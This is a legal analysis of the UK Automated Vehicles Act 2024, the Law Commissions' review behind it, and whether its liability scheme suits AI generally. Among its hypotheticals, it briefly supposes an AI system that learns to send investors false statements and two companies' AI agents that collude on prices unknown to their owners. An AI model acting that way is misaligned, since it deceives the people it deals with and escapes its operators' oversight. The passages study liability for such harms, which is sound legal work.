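# The automated vehicles regime and the Law Commission's thinking on AI liability

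## Why self-driving vehicles needed new liability rules

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the British statute on vehicles that drive themselves. It grew out of a review from 2018 to 2022 by two law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which designed a scheme that specifies in advance who is responsible for such a vehicle. Other kinds of AI raise the same problem, which raises the question of whether the scheme is a model for AI liability generally. *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper published by the Law Commission of England and Wales in July 2025, warns of liability gaps, where an AI system causes harm and no person or company is legally liable for it, but barely mentions the scheme.

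Parliament created the two bodies (together, "the Law Commissions") under the Law Commissions Act 1965 to promote law reform. They are independent and cannot change the law themselves. On a project like this one, they publish provisional proposals, ask for responses, revise the proposals, and send final recommendations to ministers, who decide whether to act on them.

If a car runs a red light and injures a cyclist, the law can respond in four ways. The cyclist can sue the driver in negligence, which is civil liability for harm caused by breaching a duty to take reasonable care. If the brakes were defective, the cyclist can claim against the manufacturer under Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987. This is product liability, a form of strict liability, so the cyclist has to prove the defect and the damage but not that anyone was at fault. The state can prosecute the driver, who may go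 to prison. If a company needs official approval to do business, a regulator can sanction it without a criminal trial, for example by ordering it to fix a fault, charging it a civil penalty or suspending the approval.

### What fails when nobody is driving

*Automated Vehicles* (2022), the joint final report of the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, started from the fact that most legal responsibilities for driving fall on the human behind the wheel. In an ordinary accident, the negligent driver is liable and the driver's insurer covers that liability. If no driver was negligent, the insurer may have no liability to cover. Parliament had already dealt with this part of the problem in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 by making the insurer pay the victim directly.

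The criminal law was harder. The Law Commissions used speeding as their example. A camera catches a car doing 37 miles an hour in a 30 zone, and the police send a notice of intended prosecution to the registered keeper. The keeper produces data showing that the car was driving itself. It is then unclear who committed the offence. The same problem arises with much more serious crimes. The Law Commissions counted eight offences of causing death or serious injury by driving, and courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for offences of this kind between 2009 and 2018.

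The existing rules were also divided in a way that did not suit self-driving vehicles. Both international agreements and British law have one set of rules for how manufacturers design vehicles and another for how drivers behave. An automated driving system (the hardware and software that together do all the driving) belongs under both, because it is equipment that also determines how the car behaves on the road. Checking it once before sale is not enough, since road rules keep changing. The government changed the Highway Code 14 times between 2016 and 2019.

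### The review of 2018 to 2022

The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit, requested new rules in 2018, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022). The terms of reference covered who the "driver" or responsible person is, and how to divide civil and criminal responsibility when a human and a system share control. They did not cover whether automated vehicles are a good idea.

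The Law Commissions had never before been asked to write reforms for a technology not yet in common use. They acknowledged the risk of guessing wrong, and left regulators and later policymakers more discretion than they would have done in a mature industry.

The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission consulted three times. The first paper, in November 2018, covered safety and both criminal and civil liability, and drew 178 written responses. The second, in October 2019, covered passenger services and drew 109. The third, in December 2020, set out a whole regulatory framework and drew 117. In total, the commissions received 404 responses and held more than 350 meetings. They published their joint report, with 75 recommendations, on 26 January 2022. Four choices in the report matter most for liability.

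### A sharp line between assistance and self-driving

Engineers usually describe driving automation with the six levels published by SAE International, a professional engineering association. The levels reflect what the designer intended a feature to do, and no test conclusively places a feature at a given level. The Law Commissions needed something a regulator could verify, so they did not tie their scheme to the levels.

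The Law Commission argued for a single line between driver assistance and self-driving, even though automation is technically a continuum and a very good driver assistance feature may look much like a self-driving one. It reasoned that someone in the driving seat who has been told they may look away from the road cannot fairly be held to account for what they fail to notice. There therefore has to be a definite point at which responsibility for the driving leaves that person. Beyond it, the person becomes a "user-in-charge", someone who is in a position to control a vehicle that is driving itself but is not responsible for how it drives.

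The line leaves the user-in-charge one job, which is to take over the driving if the vehicle issues a "transition demand", a timed request to do so. A substantial minority of those who responded on this point objected that a vehicle should only be called self-driving if it could stop safely out of the traffic when the human ignored the request.

The Law Commissions replied that on motorways where every lane carries traffic, this would ask more of a machine than of a human driver and might delay the technology for too long. They settled for two safeguards. The user-in-charge becomes responsible for the driving again when the transition period ends, whether or not they have taken control. The vehicle must also act to reduce the risk, at a minimum by making a controlled stop in its lane with hazard lights flashing.

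Some consultees doubted that a person could ever take over safely on the move without far more than ten seconds' warning, the minimum transition period in the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. A literature review that the Department for Transport published in April 2021 found no single accepted figure. The Law Commissions declined to set one and put the burden on the company seeking authorisation to show that its warning is long enough. This is probably the weakest part of the legal line, because responsibility passes at an exact moment while the evidence on how people recover their attention is imprecise.

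### No label for a vehicle that needs watching

The second choice, which follows from the first, is that a vehicle should not count as self-driving if it is safe only while a human monitors the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. The Law Commissions relied on what consultees called the "problem of passivity". A robust body of research shows that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it themselves, and once their eyes and minds wander they are poorly placed to prevent a collision. Fairly reliable systems can make this worse. The Law Commissions cited work by P. Koopman and B. Osyk on systems that fail often enough to be dangerous but too rarely to keep the supervisor alert.

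Other countries had been less strict. Under German law, the driver may look away but is expected to take over when "obvious circumstances" require it. Under French law, the driver is expected to respond to police officers and emergency vehicles. Under the SAE's description of Level 3, a user should notice and deal with a burst tyre. The Law Commissions had "grave reservations" about all of these. Fully attentive drivers often handle a blow-out badly (612 people died in such incidents in the United States in 2019), so a driver who has been reading email is unlikely to do better. The Commissions also worried that such lists would come to be based on what the system cannot do, rather than on what a distracted person can be expected to notice, and that the human would then be blamed for the system's failures.

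Most consultees agreed, though the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the industry's trade association, warned against taking the principle too far. It raised the case of a small fire inside the car that does not affect the driving system. The Law Commissions accepted that the user-in-charge should react to a fire, but said that doing so is not part of driving.

The more damaging objection concerned people outside the vehicle. In the third consultation paper, the Law Commissions had provisionally said that a vehicle could still be self-driving if a remote member of staff monitored it through a screen. A significant minority of consultees found it inconsistent that monitoring from the driving seat would disqualify a vehicle when monitoring from an office would not. The Law Commissions changed their position, and the final test is the same wherever the human sits, which makes the principle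 considerably stronger. Remote staff may answer a vehicle's request for help, for instance by identifying an unexpected object, but its safety must not depend on their watching it.

### One company that answers

Car makers, software developers and other firms may all contribute to a self-driving vehicle, under many different business arrangements. After a crash, an outsider would struggle to work out whose part or whose code was to blame. The Law Commissions therefore wanted a single registered company as the first point of reference "whatever the internal structures". This company, which they called the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), puts the vehicle forward for authorisation and then answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives itself. The ASDE may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership of the two. It must have been closely involved in assessing the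 vehicle's safety, be of good repute, and have enough money to deal with regulatory action and organise a recall.

The Law Commissions widened this responsibility after consultation. They had originally called the responsible company an "automated driving system entity", which suggested that it was answerable only for the software. Consultees pointed out that nobody can separate the safety of the system from the safety of the vehicle around it, so the Law Commissions changed the name to make the company answerable for the whole vehicle.

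Consultees complained mainly about cost. Some feared that the financial requirements would be "prohibitive" for smaller and more agile firms. The developer Five AI thought that the sum required should depend on how a company sells and deploys its vehicles as well as on how many there are. Oxbotica, another developer, proposed insurance in place of reserves. The Law Commissions agreed that a firm might qualify by showing suitable insurance, and left ministers to set the details in regulations. This gives start-ups a reasonable way to qualify but postpones the question of how much cover is enough.

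Responsibility for an accident can still be disputed after one company is named as the ASDE. An insurer that has paid a victim can claim against the manufacturer or anyone else legally liable for the accident. But that dispute comes after the victim has the money, and the regulator can deal with the ASDE without waiting for the outcome.

### Sanctions where a driver would face prosecution

If a self-driving car speeds, neither the user-in-charge nor, ordinarily, the company (the ASDE) would face prosecution. The police would pass the case to a regulator, which would find out from the company how and why it happened. Rather than simply fining the company £130, as might happen to a human driver, the regulator could issue a warning, impose a civil penalty, order the company to compensate those affected or fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation. It could also recommend that the company's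 managers meet the victims face to face.

The Law Commissions wanted a "no-blame safety culture", in which companies learn from mistakes and stop them from recurring. They suspected that most breaches would come from missed signs or out-of-date maps after a change in the speed limit. Punishing someone for such an error does little good, but an order to correct the map could fix the fault in every vehicle that relies on it. They also drew on Law Commission work from 2010, which found criminal enforcement against businesses expensive, slow and uncertain. When they first proposed the idea, 84 of the 101 consultees who answered agreed and six disagreed.

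The law firm DAC Beachcroft and the accountancy firm KPMG wanted the user-in-charge to lose protection from liability if they switched the system on when it was not capable of driving itself. The Law Commissions replied that this would give manufacturers a reason to write ever longer terms of use. A clause might, for example, forbid use in heavy rain and leave the user to decide whether the rain was heavy or moderate. The Commissions thought it better to require a system that will not switch on in conditions it cannot handle. They did withdraw the protection from anyone who deliberately tricks the system, for example by putting a weight on the driving seat so that it seems occupied.

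A bigger worry is that companies get off too lightly. Human drivers who kill are frequently imprisoned, and the public often wants longer sentences. The Law Commissions' third consultation paper described a "radical asymmetry" between the treatment of drivers and of companies. In response, the Commissions recommended making it a crime for an ASDE to mislead the regulator or withhold information relevant to safety, because the regulator depends on what companies tell it. A company that hid poor test results could be prosecuted, and so could its senior managers, with heavier penalties if someone died or was seriously injured as a result.

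Of the 73 consultees who responded on these offences, 49 agreed. Only Oxbotica disagreed, calling criminal sanctions "not practicable" for automated vehicles. But the offences punish dishonesty and concealment, not bad driving alone. A company that told the regulator everything would commit none of them, even if its car then killed a pedestrian. A consultation cannot establish whether the public would accept that after a real death.

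### Product liability left for a wider review

The Law Commissions were much less ambitious about civil liability. They judged the 2018 insurer scheme "good enough for now" and wanted to review it after some practical experience. In *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*, the barrister McCormick (2022) wrote that many people were disappointed, because the 2018 Act left it unclear when an automated vehicle has "caused" an accident. For example, it is unclear whether a self-driving car that stops without warning has caused the collision if a third car hits the car behind it. Most insurers wanted guidance so that they could price the risk. Many lawyers preferred to let the courts decide case by case, as did the Law Commissions.

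Product liability matters when the insurer tries to recover its money from the manufacturer. The Law Commissions identified problems with how the law of defective products treats software, but they did not consider reform essential for introducing automated vehicles. They recommended that the government review product liability law, including the Consumer Protection Act 1987, in the light of emerging technologies. McCormick reported that they wanted the review to cover product liability as a whole, not just vehicles. The Law Commission of England and Wales published its own proposals on product liability in 2026.

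## Who answers for a crash under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024. According to its official notes, the Act implements the recommendations of the Law Commissions' review, and it mostly does. But Parliament left compensation for victims almost entirely to an earlier statute, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, so who answers for a crash depends on both Acts. The main liability provisions of the 2024 Act were still not in force in December 2026.

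### Which vehicles count as self-driving

Under section 1 of the 2024 Act, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". This definition puts into law the Law Commissions' view that a car is not self-driving if somebody has to watch it. The test applies to particular places and conditions, so a car may pass on a motorway but fail in a town centre.

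Under the Act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it reaches "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" if the risk of its committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Section 2 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to set out the detail in a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Law Commissions had treated the required level of safety as a political choice for ministers, and Parliament narrowed that choice by writing a minimum into the statute. The minimum is higher than the average driver's standard, since the average driver is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk. But it is a standard for approving vehicles, and the Act gives an injured pedestrian no right to sue because a car fell short of it.

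Section 3 allows the Secretary of State to authorise a single vehicle or a whole type. The authorisation must specify each self-driving feature, where and when it may operate, whether it needs a user-in-charge, and how it switches on and off. The last item matters because a criminal case may depend on whether the feature was on at a given second.

### The ASDE's continuing duties

Every authorised vehicle must have an ASDE at all times, and a public register records which company it is. Under section 6 of the 2024 Act, the ASDE is generally responsible for making sure the vehicle keeps passing the self-driving test. If a speed limit changes, or a software update makes the car worse at spotting cyclists, the ASDE must deal with it.

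The Act requires the company to have good repute, sound finances and competence. It drops the Law Commissions' condition that the company must have been closely involved in assessing the vehicle's safety, although ministers could restore that by regulation. The Act gives the role of the Law Commissions' "regulator" to the Secretary of State, who can share the power to impose civil sanctions with the traffic commissioners, the officials who license bus and lorry operators.

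Under section 8, the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, breaches a requirement or no longer passes the test. Suspicion is enough to suspend it during an inquiry. The Secretary of State can also end the authorisation if the ASDE goes out of business, in which case owners could lose a feature they had paid for.

### The user-in-charge's immunity

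Section 46 of the 2024 Act limits the role of user-in-charge to someone inside the vehicle while an authorised feature is on. Under section 47, that person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. This immunity can continue after the user takes control. If the car swerves towards a cyclist and the user grabs the wheel too late, the user is still immune, provided their own driving from then on met the standard of a careful and competent driver.

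The immunity does not cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge can still face a drink-driving charge. Section 48 also excludes unpaid tolls, bad parking by a user who then walks away, and deliberate interference with the vehicle's equipment to make the feature work where it should not. Section 54 creates an offence of using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state, such as with visibly bald tyres. The danger must have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the feature was switched on. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

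Anyone who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. The best evidence will usually be the vehicle's data, which the user probably does not hold.

### The car hits a pedestrian while driving itself

Suppose a car is driving itself through a town with a user-in-charge in the driving seat. A pedestrian looking at a phone steps off the kerb, and the car hits them. A careful driver would have braked in time.

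Under section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is liable for the damage if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was at fault. The legal scholar James Goudkamp called the 2018 Act "by far the most significant legal development" in the United Kingdom on civil liability for automated vehicles.

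Suppose a court values the pedestrian's injuries at £400,000 and finds the pedestrian 25% to blame for stepping out without looking. Section 3 allows the court to reduce the damages in the ordinary way, so the insurer pays £300,000.

The insurer can then try to get the money back. Section 5 of the 2018 Act makes anyone else who is liable to the pedestrian for the accident liable to the insurer in the same way. In effect, the insurer takes over the pedestrian's claim and has to prove it. If the car had a defective sensor, the manufacturer may be strictly liable under product liability law, and the insurer may recover the whole £300,000. If a software firm tested its code carelessly, the claim would be in negligence. If nobody was careless and nothing was defective, the insurer recovers nothing. The insurer also cannot make a profit, so if it settled with the pedestrian for £250,000 and then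 recovered £300,000, it would owe the pedestrian the other £50,000.

None of this depends on which company is the ASDE. Part 1 of the 2024 Act does not make the ASDE liable to the victim or to the insurer. If the ASDE also built the car, the insurer may well sue it as the manufacturer.

The ASDE does have to face the Secretary of State. A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence, or incur a penalty charge, had a person been in control. Failing to brake for a pedestrian whom a careful driver would have seen could qualify, as careless driving. The Secretary of State can demand documents, summon staff for interview and, with a warrant, search the company's premises. Three kinds of civil sanction are available:

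- A compliance notice under section 34 orders the company to take steps that make a similar infraction less likely.
- A redress notice under section 35 orders it to put right or compensate for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users.
- A monetary penalty under section 36 goes to the state. Regulations will set the maximum, possibly as a share of turnover.

A redress notice is the regulator's only power that can get money to the victim, who can recover any sum it awards as a debt. But the Secretary of State decides whether to issue one, and a pedestrian whom the insurer has already paid in full would have little left to claim. Redress notices look more useful for people stuck behind a stalled robotaxi. The Law Commissions had also proposed formal warnings and face-to-face meetings between managers and victims. The Act provides for neither, though the Secretary of State can still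 send a warning letter.

The user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for careless or dangerous driving, even if a pedestrian dies. The authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) is not prosecuted for those offences instead. General offences such as corporate manslaughter still apply to companies, but the 2024 Act does not make it an offence for a company's car simply to drive badly.

### The same crash after an ignored transition demand

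Now suppose the car had asked the user to take over some time before it reached the pedestrian. Under section 7 of the 2024 Act, the transition period that follows such a request must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely until it ends. The car must then give a further alert. If the user still does nothing, the car must "deal safely" with the situation. Here the user sleeps through both the request and the alert, and the car hits the pedestrian while slowing to a stop in its lane.

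The same insurer pays the same £300,000. Schedule 2 to the 2024 Act amends the 2018 Act so that a vehicle is "driving itself" whenever it is travelling with an authorised feature on. If the feature stays on during the emergency stop, the pedestrian still does not need to prove fault. The sleeping user may also have been negligent, but the motor policy would normally cover that, so the insurer bears the cost unless it can prove a claim against someone else.

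The ASDE faces the same inquiry, but the Secretary of State will also want to know whether a sleeping person could have perceived the alert, whether the warning was long enough, and why the car did not stop in time.

The user's position changes most. Under section 48 of the 2024 Act, the immunity ends with the transition period, and the user can then be prosecuted as a driver who took no action. But the immunity returns if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with an unresponsive user. The user only has to produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

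This could protect sleeping users more often than Parliament seems to have intended. A defence lawyer would argue that a car that runs someone over while stopping has not dealt safely with the situation. The strength of that argument depends on how precisely ministers write the authorisation requirements. If the requirements specify a type of controlled stop and the car performs it correctly, the argument will probably fail. If they only repeat the words "deal safely", convictions will be hard to get.

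### A robotaxi with nobody in charge

In the third version, the car is a robotaxi carrying only a passenger in the back. The insurer of whoever is using the vehicle pays the pedestrian and can then pursue the same kinds of claim. The user is most likely the company running the service.

Two regulated companies, the ASDE and the no-user-in-charge (NUIC) operator, may now have to answer to the Secretary of State. The operator is a licensed company with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. One firm may hold both roles. Under section 12 of the 2024 Act, ministers "may" set up the licensing scheme for operators, but in practice they will have to, because section 53 makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it unless a licensed operator oversees the journey.

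The Secretary of State cannot impose a civil sanction on the ASDE for the infraction if the operator's breach of its licensing requirements wholly caused it. The word "wholly" makes this exception narrow. Suppose the robotaxi had reported a failing camera that morning and the operator's staff left it in service. The operator is clearly at fault, but arguably so is the driving system, because it kept driving with a failing camera. The ASDE could probably still be sanctioned, and each firm would have good reason to blame the other.

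The robotaxi had no user-in-charge to prosecute, and the passenger was not driving. But if the company ran it without an authorised feature or a licensed operator, the company committed the section 53 offence. The maximum penalty for an individual who causes a death this way is life imprisonment.

### False or missing safety information

Companies face criminal liability mainly for what they tell, or fail to tell, the regulator. Under section 24 of the 2024 Act, an ASDE or NUIC operator, or a firm applying to become one, commits an offence if it gives the Secretary of State false or misleading information that bears on safety, or fails to provide such information when required. Information bears on safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The prosecution does not have to prove intent to mislead, but the company has a defence if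 it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Destroying or altering the information is also an offence, but only if the person intended to keep the truth from the regulator. The maximum sentence for an individual is five years.

Section 25 raises the maximum prison sentence to 14 years when someone dies or suffers serious injury, but only if the crash matches the risk that the company hid. Suppose a firm's application left out tests showing that its cars often fail to detect pedestrians in low sun. The aggravated offence would be available if one of those cars then killed a pedestrian at sunset, but not if it killed someone because a wheel fell off.

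A senior manager who consents to or connives in the company's offence also commits it. So does the person the company nominated as responsible for the information, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the offence.

The 2024 Act has separate offences for marketing that confuses driver assistance with self-driving. Under section 79, a business that markets an unauthorised car in a way likely to make drivers think it can safely and legally drive itself faces a fine, and individuals can go to prison for up to two years.

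### Why insurers worry about data and costs

Insurers have to pay first and find out later whether they can recover the money. They need the car's records to decide whether it was driving itself and whether a manufacturer or software firm is to blame. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* noted that the 2018 Act did not address recording vehicle data or access to it, even though Germany had already required "black boxes", and that members of the House of Lords had raised the gap.

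The Law Commissions recommended a legal duty to disclose data to insurers where they need it to decide claims fairly and accurately. The 2024 Act does not impose that duty, but section 14 allows regulations to require an ASDE or operator to share information with private businesses, including insurers, for a stated purpose. Section 42 makes it a crime to pass on information obtained in this way, or use it for another purpose, without legal authority. Until ministers make the regulations, an insurer has no specific right under the Act to the data, which will often be held by the company the insurer wants to sue.

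The Act also provides for independent inspectors who investigate crashes to prevent future ones. Their findings could be valuable to an insurer, but inspectors are not allowed to give an opinion on blame or liability, and regulations will determine whether courts can admit their reports as evidence.

Even with better data, it would remain unclear when an automated vehicle has "caused" an accident, because Parliament amended the 2018 Act without explaining this. An insurer seeking to recover its costs from a manufacturer must also still rely on negligence and product liability law. Insurers will therefore tend to bear the cost of crashes that nobody can explain, and eventually pass it on to policyholders through premiums.

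### What is in force in December 2026

The scheme cannot operate until the Statement of Safety Principles takes effect. Section 2 of the 2024 Act prevents the Secretary of State from authorising any vehicle before then, and both Houses of Parliament must first approve the statement. Until a vehicle is authorised, there can be no ASDE or user-in-charge.

The government published a draft statement of safety principles for consultation on 17 June 2026. The draft contains ten principles, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The accompanying ministerial statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, groups the expected behaviour under five themes, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The consultation closed on 9 September. The industry body ITS UK supported the draft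 as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it aimed to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027. That timetable looks tight, because the parliamentary votes and the detailed regulations on authorisation and operators must come first.

Part 5, which creates permits for automated passenger services, has been in force since 15 May 2026. A permit exempts a service from taxi, private hire and bus law. It does not make anyone an ASDE or give anyone immunity. Permits can last up to five years, but Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* reports that the first pilots will get about 12 to 18 months. The government grants the permit, but a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing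 authority, which counts as given if the authority does not reply within six weeks.

In London that authority is Transport for London. The London Assembly Transport Committee, in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), argued that ministers should give Transport for London full power to grant permits. The committee also complained that Transport for London had set no date for publishing guidance on how it will decide.

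On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in self-driving cars, each with a licensed driver on board. Popa (2026) explained in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Transport for London had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the driver must stay ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout. At the time, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process, and in October the Transport Committee reported that no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched anywhere in Europe. If one of the Wayve cars hit a pedestrian today, the police would start with the driver, who could not claim the new immunity.

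## What the 2025 AI paper takes from the vehicle rules and what it leaves out

The Law Commission published *AI and the Law* on 31 July 2025, fourteen months after the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 became law. The 30-page discussion paper covers problems that AI might cause in private, criminal and public law, and mentions driving in only four places.

The Law Commission listed Waymo's driverless taxi rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles as a sign of progress in AI, alongside systems that predict protein structures and play the board game Go. In an endnote, it cited the 2022 vehicles report as AI work it had already completed. It explained "domain", or field of use, by contrasting a model that helps to drive a car with one that drafts a marketing campaign. It also used causing death by careless driving to explain causation, but this was the ordinary offence, committed by a human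 driver.

The 2025 paper does not discuss the 2024 Act, the ASDE or the user-in-charge, and it makes no proposals for reform. In its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, the Law Commission described the aim as raising awareness and helping to identify the areas most in need of reform. The law firm Steptoe's *AI and the Law* describes the paper as building on the vehicles project, but this overstates the connection, because the Law Commission cited the project without applying any of its solutions. The Law Commission deliberately kept the paper general and explored only one possible reform, making AI systems legal persons, so the omission does not mean that it had rejected those solutions.

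The Law Commission named a central team of three: Laura Burgoyne (team manager), Michael Workman (lead lawyer, on secondment from Steptoe) and Saiba Ahuja (research assistant). It did not name Sarah Green, a law professor who had overseen its work on smart contracts and digital assets, according to Chambers' *About Sarah Green*. Green had left the post of Commissioner for Commercial and Common Law in September 2024, so the 2025 AI paper is not evidence of what she thinks. David Hertzell led that team in the interim, until Green's successor, Solène Rowan, started on 8 September 2025.

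### How a liability gap could arise

An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and someone else has to answer for what it does. The Law Commission thought it would be hardest to hold someone responsible for systems that are autonomous (they need little human input) and adaptive (their behaviour changes as they learn), because the people behind them find it harder to predict or control what the systems do. Often even the developers cannot explain a particular output.

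The Law Commission did not claim that liability gaps are inevitable, or that every gap needs filling. The law already leaves many harms without a liable person, so what matters is whether a gap defeats the purpose of civil or criminal liability. The Law Commission illustrated the problem with a domestic robot, a system that writes to investors and a medical diagnosis tool, but did not compare these examples with the vehicle scheme. The comparisons below are this report's own.

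### A domestic robot injures an infant

In a hypothetical case, a household robot cleans and does minor repairs without supervision. Its makers tested it rigorously, met every applicable standard, and designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them. It injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can tell why. It may have misclassified the child as rubbish, or calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the child could not make a mess.

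If the family sued in negligence, the makers would argue that they could not reasonably have foreseen the injury, since nothing like it had happened in an enormous number of tests. The Law Commission doubted that this argument would work, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable and the defendant does not need to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. A robot that moves around the same rooms as a baby might hurt the baby somehow. But the family could still lose, because the makers did not breach their duty of care if they took all reasonable precautions.

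Under the vehicle scheme, if a self-driving car had hit the child, the motor insurer would have to pay first, however careful the makers had been. A similar rule for cleaning robots would close the gap, but the vehicle scheme depends on compulsory motor insurance, and the owners of cleaning robots do not have to insure them.

The gap is also narrower than the example suggests, because the Law Commission considered only negligence here. A robot is a physical product, so the family could claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 without proving fault. They would have to prove that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A cleaning robot that attacks a baby probably meets that test.

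Copying the insurer scheme would also raise a fairness question. A child injured by a robot would get compensation automatically, while a child injured in the same way by a careful human cleaner might get nothing. Parliament accepted a similar difference between people injured by self-driving cars and people injured by careful human drivers. Goudkamp argued in *Automated vehicle liability and AI* that Parliament had not adequately considered the alternatives.

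### An AI system misleads investors

In the second example, a company uses an AI system to handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products attract more money, and it sends them without any employee checking. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to induce people to invest by knowingly or recklessly making false statements.

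The Law Commission thought knowledge and recklessness might both be hard to prove. The company did not know about any particular false statement. It was reckless only if it unreasonably took a risk it was aware of, and it could argue that the risk had seemed remote. There might therefore be no crime, although an employee who knowingly sent the same messages would have committed one. The Law Commission noted that one academic, M. Dsouza, believes criminal law can cope with AI, at least in the medium term.

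Civil sanctions apply to an ASDE when its car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, regardless of what anyone at the company knew. A financial regulator with similar powers could order a company to fix its system and compensate investors.

This approach suits driving better than lying, though, because the regulator can judge whether driving was careless from how the car moved, whatever the driver was thinking. Whether someone lied depends on what they knew, so to decide whether a false message would have been an offence if a person had sent it, the regulator would have to invent that person's beliefs.

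The 2024 Act's offence of giving the regulator false safety information is a better model, because it needs no proof of intent and requires the company to prove it was diligent. A similar offence for statements to investors would make the company justify letting the system write to them unchecked. The vehicle scheme's insurer would not cover investors' losses on bad investments, because it pays only for death, injury and property damage.

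### A medical tool with many makers

In the third example, a healthcare provider hires a company to build a diagnostic tool. The company adapts another developer's foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A data specialist helps prepare the medical data, and a software firm builds the program around the model. The tool then harms a patient.

The provider probably owes the patient a duty of care, but it may not have breached that duty if its staff used the tool properly. The Law Commission found it much less clear whether the other firms owed the patient one. Courts usually consider how close a defendant was to the victim and how much control it had. The provider treats the patient but had little say in the tool's design, while the data specialist never meets the patient but may have had a large influence on the diagnosis. Even if the patient knew whom to sue, they might need expensive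 experts, and the developer might refuse to release technical details that are trade secrets.

The Law Commission acknowledged that long supply chains are not new. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the courts allowed a claim against the manufacturer rather than the retailer. The diagnostic tool differs from the ginger beer because it has several manufacturers rather than one obvious one.

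If medical tools had an ASDE, a regulator could hold one company responsible for the whole tool. But an ASDE is not liable to victims, so a patient would also need an insurer, which would pay the patient and then work out which firm was to blame. The insurer could afford the experts needed to do this.

It would also need the developer's data, just as motor insurers need data from the car. When even the developer struggles to explain a system, access to that data could matter as much as having a single company to deal with.

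### Doctors who must check and drivers who need not

The Law Commission also worried about people who rely on AI too much. It pointed to lawyers who had cited cases that an AI system made up, and it had little sympathy for them because citations are easy to check. Doctors are in a harder position. If a tool diagnoses a tumour and recommends chemotherapy, the doctor has to decide whether to believe it, and a doctor who wrongly overrules it might be negligent.

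The Law Commission cited research on chest X-rays in which AI working alone made the right diagnosis in 92% of cases, radiologists alone in 74%, and radiologists with AI assistance in 72%. If those figures are typical, a doctor's check can make the result worse while leaving the doctor responsible for it. An endnote in the paper cites an article in which T. Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", people who bear the liability for systems that others designed, but the Law Commission did not take the idea further.

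Unlike a doctor using an AI tool, a user-in-charge is not responsible for the driving while the vehicle drives itself, because the Law Commissions accepted in 2022 that people are bad at monitoring machines. Applying the same reasoning to medicine would require a regulator to approve a tool as safe to use without a doctor checking its output. Until that happens, the doctor is like a driver using driver assistance, who remains responsible throughout.

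Even with that approval, the user-in-charge's immunity would give doctors limited protection, because it is an immunity from prosecution and doctors are more likely to face negligence claims or professional discipline. The case for removing the human check is also weaker in medicine, because a radiologist can usually study a scan for as long as necessary, while a driver may have only a second or two to react to a pedestrian.

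### Why the scheme is hard to transfer

The vehicle scheme suits cars because the government can approve them before they go on the road, their users must have insurance, they do one defined task, and human drivers provide a standard to judge them by. General-purpose AI models mostly lack these advantages.

Under the prior approval system for vehicles, the Secretary of State can test a car for motorways and authorise it for motorways only. A foundation model has no such fixed use. As the Law Commission explained, other firms retrain these models and build them into their own products, so tests on the original model may be a poor guide to how a later version will behave. A regulator would also have to decide which of those firms should be the equivalent of the ASDE.

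**Compulsory insurance.** Motor insurers have long records of crashes and a fairly good idea of what an injury costs. An AI model's output might libel someone, lose a company's money or give bad medical advice, and an insurer would struggle to set one price for all those risks. The Law Commission warned that legal uncertainty can itself make insurance hard to obtain.

Driving is a defined task. Traffic law lists what a car must not do, and the 2024 Act uses that list. No such list exists for an AI agent that books holidays, negotiates prices and writes code. The Law Commission imagined two competitors' agents colluding on prices without either company knowing. Competition law covers price-fixing, but no regulator could list everything such an agent might do wrong.

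The government can hold a car to a human standard by asking whether it is at least as safe as a careful and competent driver. The Law Commission doubted that a human professional is the right comparison for a system that is better than people at some things and worse at others. The comparison still works reasonably well for a tool that only reads X-rays, but it works badly for a model that does thousands of different jobs.

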